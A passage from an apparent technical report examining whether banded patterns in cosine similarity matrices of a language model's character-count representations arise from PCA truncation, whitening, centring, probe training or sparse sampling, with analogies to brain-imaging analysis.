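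The walk's similarity matrix is less like Haiku's. Before centring, the expected cosine between steps i and j, where i is earlier, is √(i/j). This is always positive and falls steadily as j moves away from i, so the matrix has no dark bands.

A pull towards the origin makes the early components less dominant in the spectrum. If each step first shrinks the current vector by a fraction α, the early components' share of the variance falls as α grows. At α = 1, every point is independent noise and all components have equal expected variance. The measured variances still decline from first to last, because PCA orders components by measured variance, which differs by chance. Sorting can therefore cause part of the decline in a spectrum, especially when there are few vectors.

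### Dropping components and equalising them

Dropping components and rescaling the remaining ones both change the vectors. A closed random walk, which returns to its starting point, shows each effect separately. On a circle of 150 values, its components are pairs of waves, and a pair with m cycles has a strength proportional to 1/m². The three slowest pairs span six dimensions and account for 83% of the variation. The table gives the expected cosines between centred vectors with all the waves, with only these six dimensions at their own strengths, and with the same six at equal strength.

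| Lag | All waves | Six dimensions, own strengths | Six dimensions, equal strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.44 |
| 45 | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| 53 | −0.37 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 60 | −0.44 | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| 75 | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.33 |

Dropping 17% of the variation rounds the central peak and deepens the far end, but similarity still falls all the way to lag 75. This is true for any number of waves. The slope of the truncated profile is proportional to

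−(sin θ + sin 2θ/2 + sin 3θ/3 + …),

and the sum in brackets stays positive between θ = 0 and θ = π wherever we stop it. The negative values in both columns come from centring, and neither column has a rebound.

Equal strengths produce a dark band near lag 30, a rise to just above zero near lag 53 and another fall. The profile is the sum of three cosines,

(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ) / 3.

The three waves start together at lag 0 and soon get out of step. In the unscaled version, the slowest wave is strong enough to hide the faster ones. Equalising the variances raises the third wave's relative variance to nine times its original value, which makes its swings visible.

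Statisticians call this rescaling whitening. The analyst divides each component's coordinates by their standard deviation, and some PCA software offers it as an option. If G = UΛUᵀ is the original matrix of dot products between centred vectors, whitening the first k components gives a matrix proportional to

UₖUₖᵀ,

where Uₖ contains the first k eigenvectors. The eigenvalues in Λ have disappeared, so the whitened matrix contains no information about how strong the waves were. Any two datasets whose k slowest waves span the same space give the same bands, whether they come from a count encoding, a random walk or years in Wikipedia.

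Whitening rescales each component by its own factor, the same for every count, so unlike the scaling step in a cosine, it changes the relative strengths of the waves.

In a toy model, Gurnee and colleagues project 150 dimensions onto five, and the result shows ringing without any whitening because the original spectrum was almost flat. With a spectrum that flat, the projection discards most of each vector. An analyst's projection can create strong ringing only if it discards a similarly large share of the variation.

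### How much projection could have changed Haiku's matrix

If Gurnee and colleagues did project the mean activation vectors onto six components before computing the cosines, the 95% figure limits how much that could have changed the matrix. Suppose the vectors are centred and the projection removes a fraction ε of each one's squared length. If c is the original cosine between two counts, c′ the cosine after projection and r the cosine between the two discarded parts, then

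c = (1 − ε)c′ + εr.

The values c and c′ differ by ε times the difference between r and c′. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so with ε = 0.05, projection can change an entry by at most 0.10. An entry of −0.25 in the projected matrix corresponds to an original entry between −0.29 and −0.19, or −0.24 if the discarded parts were unrelated noise.

So projection alone can't account for clear dark bands between the mean vectors. It could affect a faint outer band, since it could give two vectors at right angles a cosine of up to 0.05, positive or negative. The limit also assumes that every count loses the same 5%, but noise probably makes up more of the vectors for the largest counts, which come from the fewest lines. If two vectors each lost 20%, the limit would rise to 0.40.

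Projection could change the cosines between probes much more, by up to 0.36 per entry, because six components hold only 82% of the variation among the probes' weight vectors. A cosine of −0.25 after projection could have been between about −0.39 and −0.03 before it. If the probe matrix came from projected vectors, its fainter bands would be weak evidence.

Whitening, by contrast, can change the bands even when the retained components hold all the variation. Gurnee and colleagues do not mention whitening, and nothing suggests that they used it for these matrices. Anyone repeating the analysis should compute the cosines from unscaled vectors, because whitened vectors would produce ringing bands for most smooth encodings.

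### Smooth position vectors in other models

Slow, low-dimensional variation is common in language models. Song and Zhong estimated how many dimensions the average vectors for token positions occupy, excluding noise. Averaged across each model's layers, the estimates were about 11 for GPT-2, 13 for BERT, 10 for BLOOM and 9 for Llama 2, all on the same collection of web text. BLOOM and Llama 2 use position information only inside the attention calculation, so their later layers must compute the smooth pattern.

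The pattern also persisted with unusual input. When Song and Zhong ran GPT-2 on computer code, the ten slowest frequencies accounted for 99.5% of the squared strength in its position similarity matrix. For BLOOM on randomly chosen tokens, the figure was 95.6%. BERT's matrix was less smooth, at 70.2% on code.

They also proved that smoothness by itself leads to few dimensions. Let G be the T-by-T matrix of cosines between centred position vectors, and suppose that its m-th differences along both directions, suitably scaled and with the matrix reflected at its edges, never exceed B. Then some combination of the k slowest cosine waves approximates G with an error of at most

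6B / (8k)ᵐ,

measured as the largest eigenvalue of the difference, in absolute value, divided by T. The smoother the matrix, the larger the m for which B stays moderate, and the faster the error shrinks as k grows. No shortage of space enters the proof. Low dimension is therefore weak evidence that the model had to squeeze the positions together.

Position matrices are not always smooth, however. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems written out digit by digit. Its position matrix had abrupt breaks, and the ten slowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the squared strength. The network correctly answered more than 99% of problems like those it was trained on, but averaged under 20% on numbers with fewer than five digits. Smoothness is therefore some evidence of what a model has learned, even if it does not explain the shape of the bands.

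### Wave-shaped components can carry real information

A horseshoe can be predictable and still order the data correctly. Diaconis and colleagues tested this on 2005 votes in the US House of Representatives. They kept the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of 669 roll calls and measured how often each pair disagreed. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. Positions along the curves mostly agreed with liberalism scores from Americans for Democratic Action, an advocacy group that rates members on 20 selected votes.

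The main disagreement between the score and the analysis also reflected a real difference in voting. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, each scored 15% because they took the liberal side on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same one. The analysis placed them far apart, at ranks 248 and 373, because it separated two kinds of relatively liberal Republican who get the same score.

Machine-learning researchers have debated the same issue. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if activations follow a random walk from layer to layer, an analyst has found no pattern in how the network processes data. A commenter agreed that researchers have often misread the resulting curves, but added that their turning points can be meaningful. In a process that develops in stages, the first component tends to track progress rather than elapsed time, and the second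 tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even when that midpoint comes early or late.

For character counts, the equivalent would be a bend at a count where the model's behavior changes. The range of the data determines where a generic wave turns, so a bend that stays at the same count when the range changes would be harder to attribute to PCA.

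## Can centring, cosine normalisation or probe training create them?

Centring makes some similarities negative whatever the encoding, so a dark band beside the diagonal is weak evidence of ringing. Centring can't make a falling profile rise again on a circle, but on an interval it can brighten the far corners, as can scaling the vectors to equal length. Probe training can strengthen the fast waves and so produce clear bands from an encoding that barely rings.

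### Why analysts subtract the average

A large component common to all the vectors can hide ringing. In the earlier encoding with five equally strong dimensions, similarity falls to −0.25 and returns to +0.20. If every vector gains the same extra component, of length 3 and at right angles to the rest, each squared length grows from 1 to 10 and a cosine of s becomes (9 + s)/10. The trough is then 0.875 and the rebound 0.92, so the whole matrix looks evenly bright on a colour scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting the average vector removes the shared component, however large it is.

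The cost appears when we add up a row of the centred matrix. If v̄ is the average of all the vectors, then

Σⱼ (vᵢ − v̄) · (vⱼ − v̄) = (vᵢ − v̄) · Σⱼ (vⱼ − v̄) = 0,

because deviations from an average cancel. The row includes the dot product of vᵢ − v̄ with itself, which is positive, so the other entries must add up to a negative number. With only two vectors, the centred cosine is −1 however similar they were. With 150 unit vectors at right angles to one another, every cosine off the diagonal becomes −1/149, which no one would notice. A broad bright diagonal needs larger negative values to balance it.

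### The dispute over anticorrelated brain networks

Neuroscientists have argued about the same arithmetic. In resting-state imaging, a scanner records activity over time at thousands of points in the brain, called voxels, while a person lies still. Researchers correlate these time series to find regions that work together. Breathing and heartbeat affect almost the whole brain, which raises the correlations, so many researchers remove the global signal, the average over all voxels. In this step, called global signal regression, they fit each voxel's series as a multiple of the global signal and keep the remainder.

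A 2005 study reported that two large brain networks rise and fall in opposition. It had used global signal regression, which subtracts a fitted multiple of the brain's average signal from each voxel's signal. In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that this step makes negative correlations unavoidable. The fitted multiples average exactly 1, so the remainders add up to zero at every moment, as centred vectors do. The dot products of one voxel's remainder with all the others therefore have a negative sum.

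Their simulations include a grid of 4,096 time series that contain the same sine wave, with its timing shifted gradually across the grid by up to an eighth of a cycle. Without noise, the regression changes the correlation between series at opposite edges from 0.71 to −1. If a model encoded values along an eighth of a circle, centring would have nearly the same effect. It would change the cosine between the two ends from 0.71 to −0.97, even though the original vectors all pointed in similar directions.

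Murphy and colleagues advised against global signal regression. Michael Fox's group confirmed the proof in the same year, but found features of the opposed networks that the proof could not explain, and concluded that the regression could be useful. In a later joint assessment, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity*, Murphy and Fox (2017) agree that the mathematics forces some values to be negative but does not determine where in the brain they occur or whether they occur in the same places in different people. *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* reports anticorrelations in three mammalian species, found without using the regression.

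The same distinction applies to counts. Centring guarantees that some entries are negative, and their arrangement depends on the encoding.

### On a circle, centring keeps the order

For evenly spaced values on a circle, we can calculate exactly what centring does. Let the vectors have length one, let s be the cosine at some lag, and let c be the average of a whole row, including the 1 on the diagonal. Every row contains the same numbers, so vᵢ · v̄ = c for every value i. Averaging over i gives v̄ · v̄ = c as well. The centred dot product is therefore

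(vᵢ − v̄) · (vⱼ − v̄) = s − c − c + c = s − c.

At lag 0 this is 1 − c, the squared length of every centred vector. Dividing by it gives the new cosine:

s′ = (s − c) / (1 − c).

Since c is the squared length of the average vector, it lies between 0 and 1. The formula shifts and stretches the profile without changing the order of its values. Centring therefore cannot add a rebound to a profile that falls all the way, or remove one that is already there.

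In the five-dimension example, c is 0.20. The trough moves from −0.25 to −0.56 and the rebound from +0.20 to 0. Similarity now crosses zero at lag 25 instead of lag 30 and stays at or below zero after that, even in the bright outer band. But the climb from the trough to the opposite side of the circle grows from 0.45 to 0.56.

The similarity of the exponential encoding falls to 0.01 but stays positive. Its c is also 0.20 for the decay length used earlier. After centring, its similarity crosses zero at lag 24 and continues down to −0.23 at lag 75. Both encodings now have a bright diagonal with negative values beyond about lag 25, and only the rebound distinguishes them. The rebound is therefore better evidence of ringing than negative values are.

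### On an interval, the corners brighten

Character counts have two ends, and there the simple formula fails. If Gᵢⱼ is the original dot product, rᵢ the average of row i and g the average of the whole matrix, the centred dot product is

Gᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + g.

A value near the end has close neighbours on only one side, so its row average is lower and centring subtracts less. For a pair from opposite ends, both row averages are lower, so centring subtracts even less from their similarity. Karkada and colleagues centre the co-occurrence table in the same way when they predict the geometry of centred word vectors, so their predictions already include this effect.

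Historical years provide an example. With the exponential kernel exp(−|Δ|/σ), a range of length 2 and σ = 0.2, the row average is 0.20 in the middle and 0.10 at either end, and the overall average is 0.18. Two values a quarter and three quarters of the way along have a cosine of 0.01 before centring and −0.25 after. The cosine between the first and last values also starts near zero, but centring lowers it only to −0.02. After centring, similarity along the first row falls to −0.13 a little past the middle and then rises to −0.02, although the original kernel only declines.

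Centring can therefore change which of two distant pairs is more similar. In *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) found a comparable effect in brain scans: global signal regression changed the rank order of the correlations as well as their signs.

### The centred random walk

A random walk has no designed shape, but centring and rescaling give its similarity matrix a rebound too. Consider a long walk in a space with many dimensions, and let t run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the expected squared distance between the two ends is 1, the centred vector at t has squared length

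1/3 − t + t²,

and its dot product with the centred starting point is

1/3 − t + t²/2.

These give the following values:

| Position along the walk | Dot product with the start | Length | Cosine with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| One quarter | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Halfway | −0.04 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| Three quarters | −0.14 | 0.38 | −0.61 |
| End | −0.17 | 0.58 | −0.50 |

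The cosine in this row falls to about −0.61 three quarters of the way along, then rises to −0.50. The centred dot products keep falling to the end, so the rise comes entirely from dividing by length. The ends of a walk lie farthest from its average, and the vectors lengthen by half over the last quarter.

One difference between this rebound and the outer bands of a rippled curve with equally strong waves is that this rebound never rises above zero. But on a circle, centring can also leave a genuine rebound at zero, so the sign alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

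Its direction in the matrix is more informative. For a walk of 150 steps, the darkest entry is near step 115 in the first row (a lag of about 115), near step 120 in the row for step 38 (a lag of 82), and near step 140 in the row for step 75 (a lag of 65). These entries form a dark patch on each side of the diagonal. Ringing would put them at a roughly constant lag, in a stripe parallel to the diagonal. The closed walk in the previous section has no ends, and its centred similarities fall all the way to the opposite side.

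### Vectors of unequal length

Cosine normalisation divides each entry by positive lengths, so it can't change the entry's sign. It can change the order of the entries in a row, as it does for the random walk. It also means that centred rows no longer have to sum to zero. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* notes that, in brain data after global signal regression, each row of the covariance matrix averages zero, but a row of the correlation matrix does so only if all the series have the same variance.

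This also exposes a gap in the 2009 proof that any voxel's correlations with the others sum to zero or less. Suppose five remainders are 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −1.3 times the same series, so they add up to zero as they should. The first has correlations of +1, +1, +1 and −1 with the others, which add up to +2. At least one correlation must still be negative. So mostly positive rows in a published cosine matrix don't rule out centring.

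Centring is meant to remove a component that the vectors share, but one very long vector can make it add one. Suppose 149 unit vectors are at right angles to one another, and a 150th vector, of length 150, is at right angles to them all. The long vector adds a component of length 1 to the average. Subtracting the average gives the other 149 vectors a new component in common, and the cosines between them rise from 0 to about 0.5. In the two-layer model described earlier, the first and last position vectors did not fit the pattern of the rest. Vectors like these are best left out of the average if they are also unusually long.

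A single coordinate can cause similar trouble if its values are much larger than the others. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a coordinate 64 times as large as each of the others contributes about as much to the squared length as all the others combined, because 64² = 4,096. Centring removes this outlier dimension if it has the same value for every count. If it varies with the count, the cosines can mostly reflect that one coordinate. A steady rise would then produce something close to the four solid blocks of a straight-line encoding, a wave would produce repeated stripes, and random variation would produce a plaid of light and dark rows and columns.

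### What a probe's weights represent

Probes bring a different problem, because the weights that best predict a value from a vector may not resemble the direction in which the model encodes it. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call these weights a filter and the encoding direction an activation pattern.

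They illustrate the difference with two measurement channels and two classes. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel contains information about the class. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the second channel helps to cancel the noise in the first. The larger weight therefore doesn't show where the signal is. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

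The same thing can happen with counts. If the noise is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ at every count, the best linear classifier has the weights

wᵢ = Σ⁻¹ μᵢ,

where μᵢ is the mean activation vector for count i. Directions with little noise get large weights. Suppose a wave has strength a in the mean vectors and the noise along its dimensions has variance ν. Its strength in the probe weights is then a/ν², so a faint wave in a quiet direction can become prominent.

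Small differences in noise between dimensions can make the probes ring strongly even when the activations barely do. In the five-dimension encoding of fading strength, the constant and the waves with one and two cycles have strengths of 1, 0.72 and 0.39, and the dark band is almost invisible. Suppose their noise variances are 1, 0.85 and 0.62. Dividing each strength by the square of its noise variance gives about 1 in every case, so the probes have the flat spectrum that produces strong ringing. If the noise were greater along the fast waves instead, the probes would ring less than the activations.

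### Probe responses and probe cosines

Researchers can compare probes with one another, or record how strongly each probe responds to tokens at every count. The average response of probe i to tokens at count j is the dot product wᵢ · μⱼ. It combines a filter with an activation pattern, so each wave has strength a/ν. In the example with fading strengths, the three possible comparisons give these profiles, each scaled to 1 at lag 0:

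| Vectors compared | Strength of a wave | Trough | Value at lag 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means with means | a | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Probes with means | a/ν | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| Probes with probes | a/ν² | −0.25 | +0.20 |

All three rows describe the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues publish all three comparisons for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Differences in contrast between the plots can reflect noise as well as the shape of the count curve.

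### How training contrasts neighbouring counts

Haiku's probes are the rows of a single classifier. Training pushes each row towards the vectors for its own count and away from vectors that the classifier mistakes for that count. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the finished rows satisfy

wᵢ = (1/λ) Σₓ (yᵢ(x) − pᵢ(x)) x.

Here the sum runs over the training vectors x, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The label yᵢ(x) is 1 if the token's count is i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ(x) is the probability the classifier gives to i. The classifier mostly confuses nearby counts, so each row is roughly the sum of the training vectors for one count minus a weighted sum of those for its neighbours. This subtraction resembles the filters with negative weights in the previous section, which produced dark bands from noise.

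The subtraction weakens slow waves most, because a slow wave has almost the same value at neighbouring counts. If the probabilities for a count spread over its neighbours with a standard deviation of five counts, and nothing else varies, then on a circle of 150 values a wave with one cycle keeps about 2% of its amplitude and a wave with three cycles keeps about 18%. The amplitude of the faster wave relative to the slower one therefore grows about eightfold. This may be one reason why the variation among Haiku's probes is spread over more components than that among its mean vectors, although errors in the trained weights would have the same effect.

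The rows of the classifier's weight matrix also add up to zero, because each token's labels and predicted probabilities both add up to 1. The weights are therefore already centred, and some cosines between rows must be negative even if the analyst never subtracts an average. Without weight decay, adding the same vector to every row doesn't change the predictions, so the cosines depend partly on the initial weights.

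### From weights back to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues give a formula for converting filters into activation patterns:

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹.

The columns of W are the filters, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data, and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the filters' outputs. In the two-channel example, the formula turns weights in the ratio 1 to 2 into a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly puts all the signal in the first channel. Filters and patterns point the same way only if the channels are uncorrelated and the outputs are too.

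For a probe fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between the data and the target. If the target is 1 for tokens at count 40 and 0 for all others, this covariance is proportional to the centred mean activation vector for 40. To see how the model arranges the counts, an analyst can therefore skip the probes and compare the mean vectors. Haiku's mean vectors also show ringing, so probe training can't be the source of all its bands.

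### Probes for a model's beliefs

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied probes for a quantity that a model must infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and the model's predictions for the next number matched that curve after about 100 examples. Its internal vectors for different averages lay along a curved line, which they call a belief manifold.

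Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier at every layer to tell apart nine averages from 300 to 700. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, and the cosines between the classifier's rows varied smoothly with the average. They stress that these cosines describe how to read the average from the vectors, which can differ from how the vectors are arranged. For example, if points lie on a spiral surface in three dimensions and their classes depend only on position along one axis, all the probes lie on a single line, however much the surface twists. A probe matrix can therefore look simple when the encoding is complicated, and one that rings can exaggerate the encoding's ripples.

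An independent replication in 2026 recovered the bent curves, the high accuracy and the banded matrix of probe cosines, but not all the published numbers. Sarfati and colleagues had estimated the probe for an intermediate average from the probes on either side, then measured the cosine between this estimate and the trained probe. The replication found much lower cosines. Changing the classifier type, the centring, the layer and the interpolation method did not eliminate the difference, and neither did running the original team's code.

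The replication also found that the spectrum of the probe matrix depends on the optimiser used to train the probes. In the original study, the number of dimensions that the probes occupy grows from layer to layer and then drops at the last one. The replication reproduced this drop with AdamW, the optimiser used in the original. With L-BFGS, another standard optimiser, the drop disappeared, and three dimensions held most of the variation at every layer. Rescaling the inputs before training partly restored the drop. The model and its activations were the same throughout, so the choice of optimiser can add or remove fast waves in a probe matrix, and with them its outer bands.

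## Can sparse sampling create or hide the bands?

Sparse sampling can both create and hide the bands. With few tokens per count, noise weakens the bands and adds random similarities as large as a faint band. If an analyst skips counts, a pattern that repeats quickly can appear to repeat slowly, or the sampled counts can miss the bands. If high counts occur only on wide lines, a pattern that seems to come from the count may partly come from line width.

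### Few tokens for each count

Besides the count's own vector φ, each mean activation vector contains leftover noise, whose squared length is inversely proportional to the number of tokens. If the noise at different counts is independent, it adds nothing on average to the dot product of two counts, but it lengthens both vectors and so lowers their cosine. If Rᵢ is the share of the squared length that comes from φ(i), then

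measured cosine ≈ √(RᵢRⱼ) × true cosine.

With R = 0.5 at every count, the ringing keeps its shape but has half the contrast. For example, a trough of −0.25 shrinks to about −0.13.

The bands fade more at counts with fewer tokens. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku data, the smallest counts may have over 70 times as many tokens as the largest. If noise made up 1% of the squared length at the smallest counts, it would make up 41% at the largest. The bands would then fade towards the lower right even if the curve rippled equally throughout.

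The model can also cause such a fade. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) suggest that a representation may be most distorted for values that are rare in the training data. They found that Llama-3.1-8B made larger line-breaking errors on wider lines. Sampling more tokens would restore bands weakened by noise, but not bands the model never learned.

Noise also scatters the individual entries. The earlier estimate of 1/√D for the typical cosine between unrelated vectors assumes D equally strong dimensions. If their strengths differ, the effective dimension d takes the place of D. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, gives the general formula

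d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λ's are the variances along the principal directions of the noise. If all 768 dimensions of a vector are equally strong, the typical cosine is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three times that, about 0.11, as a threshold for significance. Few real vectors are so even. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, one direction with 500 times the variance of each of the others reduces d to 83. With d = 50, the typical random cosine is 0.14, as large as many outer bands.

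When the vectors also contain signal, the scatter is about √((1 − R²)/d) if the noise is as strong in the signal's dimensions as in the others. For R = 0.5 and d = 50, the scatter is 0.12, so we can learn almost nothing from a single entry in the weakened trough. Averaging the entries at each lag greatly reduces the scatter. With 150 counts, 107 pairs have a lag of 43, and their average has a scatter of about 0.01.

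Independent noise looks like speckle in a heatmap because its random values don't line up along the diagonals. A plot of a single row can more easily mislead. For example, the noise in the vector for count 90 has a dot product with every point on the count curve, and this dot product changes smoothly along the curve. This can produce a smooth false rebound in row 90 that the neighboring rows would not share.

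### Noise that nearby counts share

Tokens at counts 40 and 45 often come from the same line and concern the same subject. In a small sample, their mean vectors therefore share some noise, which raises the similarity at short lags and can produce a bright diagonal even if the model doesn't encode the count. This extra similarity need not be greatest at lag 1, because few lines have tokens ending at adjacent counts. Gurnee and colleagues give an average token length of about 4.5 characters, so a token ends at only one count in every four or five. A line has tokens ending at both 40 and 41 only if the second token is one character long.

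Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem with events that follow each other closely. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, examined a task with 16 conditions, some of which often came just before certain others. The similarity matrix for one brain region sorted the conditions into three groups that matched the task's structure. But the same analysis of white noise produced almost the same matrix. The noise matrix explained 84% of the variance in the real matrix's off-diagonal entries.

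The false structure came from the timing. A brain region's blood-flow response to an event typically lasts more than 12 seconds, so successive responses overlap, and a regression has to separate them. If U is the true covariance between conditions and X contains their expected time courses, the estimated patterns have the covariance

U + σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

for white noise of variance σ². Overlapping time courses give the second term off-diagonal entries. Averaging the raw scans instead of using regression didn't solve the problem. When Cai and colleagues assigned imaginary task events to scans of resting people, the matrices again had structure, and the predicted bias explained about half of it.

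An experimenter can reduce this bias by randomising the order of the conditions. Counts always rise along a line, so an analyst can't randomise their order and has to separate the texts instead.

### Comparing two halves of the text

We can divide the documents into halves A and B, calculate a mean vector for every count in each half, and take dot products only between means from different halves. The halves have no lines in common, so their noise is independent and the expected dot product for counts i and j is φ(i) · φ(j), even when i = j. The split must keep whole documents together, because assigning tokens at random would put parts of the same line in both halves.

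The cosine between the halves is still too small, because noise lengthens every vector. Suppose that R is 0.5 for the full sample. Each half has half the tokens and thus twice the noise, so R falls to 1/3. The cosine between the halves is then about 0.33 for the same count and −0.08 for two counts in the trough. Dividing the second by the first recovers the true −0.25. In general, the corrected value is

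[A(i) · B(j) + B(i) · A(j)] / (2√([A(i) · B(i)] [A(j) · B(j)])).

This correction fails when the noise is too strong. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, point out that the products under the root in the equivalent formula for correlations can be tiny or negative, which gives huge or even imaginary results. They propose a distance that avoids the division:

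½[r(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) + r(Aⱼ, Bⱼ)] − ½[r(Aᵢ, Bⱼ) + r(Bᵢ, Aⱼ)],

where r is the ordinary correlation. It averages zero when two conditions have the same pattern, and was more accurate than the corrected correlation in their simulations, although noise still shrinks it. They also recommend adding comparisons within each half to reduce the scatter. That step requires independent noise within a half, which counts from the same lines don't have.

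Splitting the data into more than two parts makes the estimate less variable. According to *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020), cross-validation with M independent parts multiplies the variance of an estimated distance by M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two parts and 1.11 for ten.

Before correction, each diagonal entry of a split-half matrix measures how well a count's vector repeats in new text. If the entry for count 140 is near zero, any bands in that row are probably noise.

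### Skipping counts

A matrix can also have too few rows to show a wave's true period. Because of aliasing, a wave with period p, sampled every Δ counts, takes the same values as a wave of frequency |1/p − 1/Δ|. For example, if a wave repeats every 60 counts and is sampled every 50, its similarities at lags 0, 50, 100 and 150 are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. A wave with a period of 300 gives the same values, because 1/50 − 1/60 = 1/300.

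Digit codes can produce slow bands in the same way. Sampling every ninth number from 0 gives 0, 9, 18, 27 and so on, whose last digits are 0, 9, 8, 7 and so on. A wave that repeats every ten numbers therefore takes ten samples to complete a cycle, and seems to have a period of 90 numbers.

To avoid aliasing, the sampling step must be less than half the shortest period in the encoding. At exactly half, part of a wave can vanish. For example, Todd and colleagues could use only the cosine for a period-2 wave in Llama-3.1-8B's number code, because the sine is zero at every whole number. The fastest of six components over 150 counts has a period of about 50, so the step should be below 25. The ten count features in Haiku are about 15 characters apart on average, or about three per cycle. Samples need to be closer together where the bands are narrower, as at Haiku's low counts.

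Even a step that satisfies this condition can hide the bands. In the earlier example of 150 values on a circle with five equally strong dimensions, the shortest period is 75, so a step of 30 is small enough. But similarity is exactly zero at lags 30 and 60, so the sampled matrix has a bright diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A step of 15 shows the trough of −0.25 and the rebound of +0.20.

Repeating the analysis with a different step exposes an alias. If the step changes from 50 to 45, a real period of 300 stays at 300, but a 60-count wave that had appeared as a period of 300 now appears as 180. Irregular spacing also helps because it covers more lags. Five evenly spaced counts have only four different lags between them, while five irregularly spaced counts can have ten.

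Shrinking a heatmap for display can have the same effects. If a program reduces a 900-by-900 matrix to 100 by 100 by keeping every ninth row and column, digit bands 10 numbers apart appear 90 numbers apart. If it averages each 9-by-9 block instead, the wave keeps 1/81 of its height and the bands nearly disappear.

### High counts only on wide lines

If each of the 28 versions of Haiku's text contains the same prose and fills its lines, the mix of widths changes with the count as follows:

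| Count | Widths that reach it | Average width | Average characters remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 56 | 46 |
| 50 | 21 | 90 | 40 |
| 100 | 11 | 123 | 23 |
| 140 | 3 | 145 | 5 |

If a model encoded line width at every token but did not encode the count, its mean vectors would therefore still change smoothly with the count. Gurnee and colleagues report that Haiku represents line width only at the line breaks, which limits this risk. But some of its count features also respond to wide lines or when the end of a line is near, so the mean vectors for high counts contain a different mix of features.

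Haiku's early attention heads estimate the character count partly from the number of tokens since the line break, so some structure in early layers could follow tokens rather than characters. Position in the document can also vary with line width. If an analyst keeps the first ten lines of every version, lines of width 15 come from the first 150 characters of the text, while lines of width 150 extend to character 1,500.

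Wrapping text at a single width gives every count similar coverage, but the count then determines how many characters remain in the line, as in the T-Tech study. Todd and colleagues also fitted their count probes only to text wrapped at 150 characters.

Balanced sampling can separate count from width by giving every count the same mix of widths. For example, an analyst could use only the 11 widths from 100 to 150 and counts from 1 to 100, and draw 50 tokens for every combination. That gives 550 tokens per count and requires about 225 lines of each width.

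The characters remaining equal the width minus the count, so no sample can hold both the width and the characters remaining fixed while the count changes. If a sample controls for width, the characters remaining fall as the count rises. A second sample can give every count the same mix of characters remaining and let the width rise. Bands that appear at the same counts in both samples are hard to attribute to the width or the characters remaining.

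The analyst can match token number and document position in a similar way, by keeping a subset of tokens in which the distribution of each is the same at neighbouring counts. Another option is to compare lines of 20 short tokens with lines of 20 long ones. Each restriction leaves fewer tokens and more noise, so the split-half check becomes more important.

A more direct test calculates the mean vector for each count at width 100 from one set of documents and at width 150 from another, then compares every pair across the two sets. If the model encodes the count, the brightest line runs through equal counts. If it encodes the characters remaining, count 40 at width 100 best matches count 90 at width 150, since both leave 60 characters. Using separate documents also keeps the noise in the two sets of means independent.

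Artificial text allows more control. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* describes prompts with several random strings of the same length, whose content can't be used to predict where a string will end. However, position 45 still occurs only in strings of at least 45 characters. Making the last string longer than the others would break this link between position and length, as would extending one line to 150 characters in text wrapped at 60. But the model might treat such a line as an error.

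### Bands that widen with the count

An example shows how averaging by lag can hide bands that widen with the count. Suppose that similarity follows the profile for five equally strong dimensions, but on the rescaled count

u = 100 ln(1 + c/50).

The bands near count 150 are then four times as wide as those near zero. Counts 1 and 58, which have a lag of 57, differ by 75 on the new scale, so they lie at the peak of the rebound, with a similarity of +0.20. Counts 56 and 113 have the same lag but differ by only 43 on the new scale, so they lie in the trough, with a similarity of −0.25. The average similarity over all pairs at that lag is about −0.12, which hides the rebound at low counts.

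Plotting similarity against the difference in u, instead of the lag, realigns the bands. The analyst can estimate the scale from the width of the central peak in each row by letting u rise quickly where the peak is narrow and slowly where it is wide. Choosing the scale that gives the clearest outer bands would be circular, since a flexible enough scale can line up random bumps. It is safer to set the scale using the central peaks in one half of the documents, then look for the outer bands in the other half.

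## Does the model use the curve that the bands describe?

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the six-dimensional space that contains its count curve. Changing its vectors within that space changes where it breaks lines, and some of its attention heads align the count curve with a similar curve for line width. No published experiment changes the outer bands while leaving the rest of the curve alone, so it is still unknown whether they matter.

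### Removing the count directions

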